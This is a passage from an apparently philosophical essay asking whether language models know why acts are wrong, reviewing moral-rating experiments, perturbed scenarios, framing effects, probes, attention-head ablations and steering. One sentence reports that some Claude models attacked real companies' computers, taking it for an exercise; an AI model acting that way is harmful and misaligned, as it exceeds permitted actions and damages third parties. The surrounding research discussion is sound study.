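Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 people whether they agreed with moral responses and whether they thought a machine had written them. People generally preferred the language models' assessments, but they were less likely to agree with a response if they believed it came from a machine. This bias is a problem for any test in which judges can guess the source before rating the response. In a later study (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, slightly above that of an expert ethicist.

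GPT-4's operations depend only on the form of its symbols, so L would be false if these high ratings showed that it knew why an act was wrong. But the participants were rating text. A good hospital leaflet explains consent more clearly than many nurses could, and readers might well find it intelligent and trustworthy. The leaflet knows nothing, and its quality is evidence of what its writers knew. The quality of GPT-4's answers might likewise come from the people whose writing it learned from.

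Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to a case that is new to it. We learn more by checking whether it responds to the morally relevant features of that case.

### Changing the facts and changing the words

If someone understands why an act is wrong, her verdict should change when a morally important fact changes, even if nearly all the words describing it stay the same. Her verdict should not change when only unimportant details do.

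In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios rose and fell almost exactly with people's (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models were relying on familiar wording. They altered 30 of the scenarios slightly, sometimes by a single letter, so that each described a very different act. 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions, ten times each.

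| What person X did | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard | "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate something | "its owner" → "its key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
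| Set traps to kill animals | "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the person who looked for the briefcase's key slightly more favourably than the one who looked for its owner. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones.

We would expect this of a system that had access only to form. Schröder and colleagues similarly argue that because the models learned from strings of tokens, their learning carries over to similar strings but not necessarily to similar meanings.

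But the results don't support L as a claim about all computers. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. The ratings from Meta's Llama 3.1 changed by 1.18 points, and those from CENTAUR, a version of Llama that researchers trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, by 1.25. Premise 1 is equally true of all four models, so it can't explain why the altered facts changed some models' ratings more than others'. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do much better.

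The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In one pair, person X helps a man in a wheelchair either across a busy intersection or "into" one. People rated the second act 1.76 on average, so they considered it fairly ethical. Some may have imagined a good reason for it, but others may have read "into" as "across" because they expected that word.

Other researchers kept the moral facts the same and changed how they presented the case or asked the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four models withstood superficial changes to the text fairly well, but often flipped when the same conflict was told from another point of view. The format of the question had an even larger effect, and in many cases determined whether a model blamed the narrator. If a hospital's chatbot condemned a surgeon when asked for a one-word label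 but excused him when asked for an explanation, we would hesitate to say that it knew whether he had acted wrongly.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material to moral scenarios could shift the models' judgments by more than 30 per cent, even where the right answer was fairly clear. The idea came from psychology experiments suggesting that people's moral judgments vary with things like background noise and the smell of cinnamon rolls.

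People's judgments also depend on how someone describes an outcome and how close they feel to those involved, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out. We don't conclude that people have no moral knowledge, so instability alone can't show that machines have none, though it can show that a particular verdict is unreliable. If a noisier corridor would have reversed a nurse's answer, she didn't know the answer, even if she was right.

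Consistent verdicts that distinguish between morally different cases wouldn't prove that a model knows their moral significance. A defender of L could say that the model had learned a more complicated rule about forms. Its answers also might not predict what it would do outside the test. Some Claude models attacked real companies' computers, which they took to be part of an exercise.

### Looking inside a language model

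Researchers can also look for internal states that correspond to harm or wrongness. They often use a probe, a simple program that learns to predict a label, such as "wrong", from the numbers inside a model. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the numbers carry information about the label. This is a correlation, and the model may not use the information. To find out, researchers have to alter the numbers and see whether the model's answers change.

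In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did both in 14 fairly small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They added "is morally" to each phrase and had the models continue it. They then added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "right", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".

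Suppose the model gives approving words a total probability of 0.7 after "comforting" and disapproving words 0.1. The score for "comforting" is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the score for "mocking" is −0.5, the model's preference for comforting over mocking is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produced this preference, concentrating on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the "mocking" phrase but replaced one head's output with what that head had produced for "comforting". If the score for mocking rose, that head was contributing to the difference between the two scores. In an earlier search of this kind, they had found ten heads in each model that seemed responsible for moral verdicts.

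However, those heads might respond to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". The researchers added pairs about manners (such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste and evidence, and ran every pair with and without "morally". Five people who didn't know what the researchers expected rated the pairs, and 227 met the researchers' criteria.

The models used the same ten heads to judge cruelty and bad manners, so these heads were not specifically moral. Their share of the total effect of all the heads for moral pairs, divided by their share for pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

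The model's moral preferences depended on the ten heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, so that it no longer varied with the phrase, the preference on moral pairs typically fell by 23 per cent with the word "morally" and by 18 per cent without it. They also tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from an existing collection, including "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten heads chosen at random.

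Even if that were so, the models might still know cruelty from bad manners. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general one for evaluating conduct, but people can have moral knowledge on either view. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete the phrase "is a matter of", the models chose the same standard as the human raters for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

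The probes could also distinguish the standards, and one kind identified the standard correctly from the output of the ten heads in 83 per cent of cases. But it was just as accurate on ten heads chosen at random, which had very little effect on the verdict. So information about morality can be present in part of a model that contributes almost nothing to its moral judgments.

Some internal states that seemed to represent morality were responding to the word "morally". An automatic method had marked certain patterns of activity as distinguishing moral from neutral text. These patterns were 70 to 99 per cent as active for descriptive phrases, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as for moral ones, and nearly inactive when the word "morally" was missing. Without the descriptive phrases for comparison, someone could easily have concluded that the patterns represented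 right and wrong.

Other results are harder to explain by vocabulary. The researchers paired almost identical sentences, such as one about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and one about driving off without fastening your own. Raters of the other pairs had treated harm to others as a moral matter and harm to oneself as a matter of prudence. A probe trained only on those other pairs picked out the moral sentence in 90 per cent of the almost identical ones. When the researchers removed the pattern associated with moral words from eight of the models, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them, and by less or not at all on other pairs. The models therefore seem to use a small amount of specifically moral information.

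The researchers could also push a verdict in a chosen direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for this method, which is called steering:

> h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the model, v is the pattern to add, and α sets how much of it to add or subtract. Liga and colleagues used the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable phrases as v. Adding it made all 14 models judge both phrases in a pair more favourably, even the one about mocking the child. The pattern clearly affects the verdict, but that doesn't show that it represents moral acceptability, just as a drink that made a judge more generous wouldn't represent mercy.

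L would be false if one of these states were about wrongness and the model could use it to think about wrongness. The experiments show that certain states vary with the moral category of a phrase and that some of them influence the verdict. Whether that makes a state *about* wrongness depends on the theory of content. Armstrong's criterion requires only that the state predict wrongness well. On theories based on function, it also matters what training selected the state for, and Harnad would want the model to interact with crying children, not just with sentences about them. The experiments covered only short English phrases and the model's next word, so they leave open whether the same states guide a model in a long conversation or when it acts.

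People also supplied the labels, so these experiments cannot distinguish a state that tracks what is wrong from one that tracks what people call wrong. If a model had learned only from the writings of slave-owners, a probe might find a very clear pattern separating "Returning a runaway slave" from "Hiding a runaway slave", and altering that pattern might reverse the model's verdict. The pattern would represent the slave-owners' approval, but researchers could discover this only if they already knew from another source that the slave-owners were mistaken.
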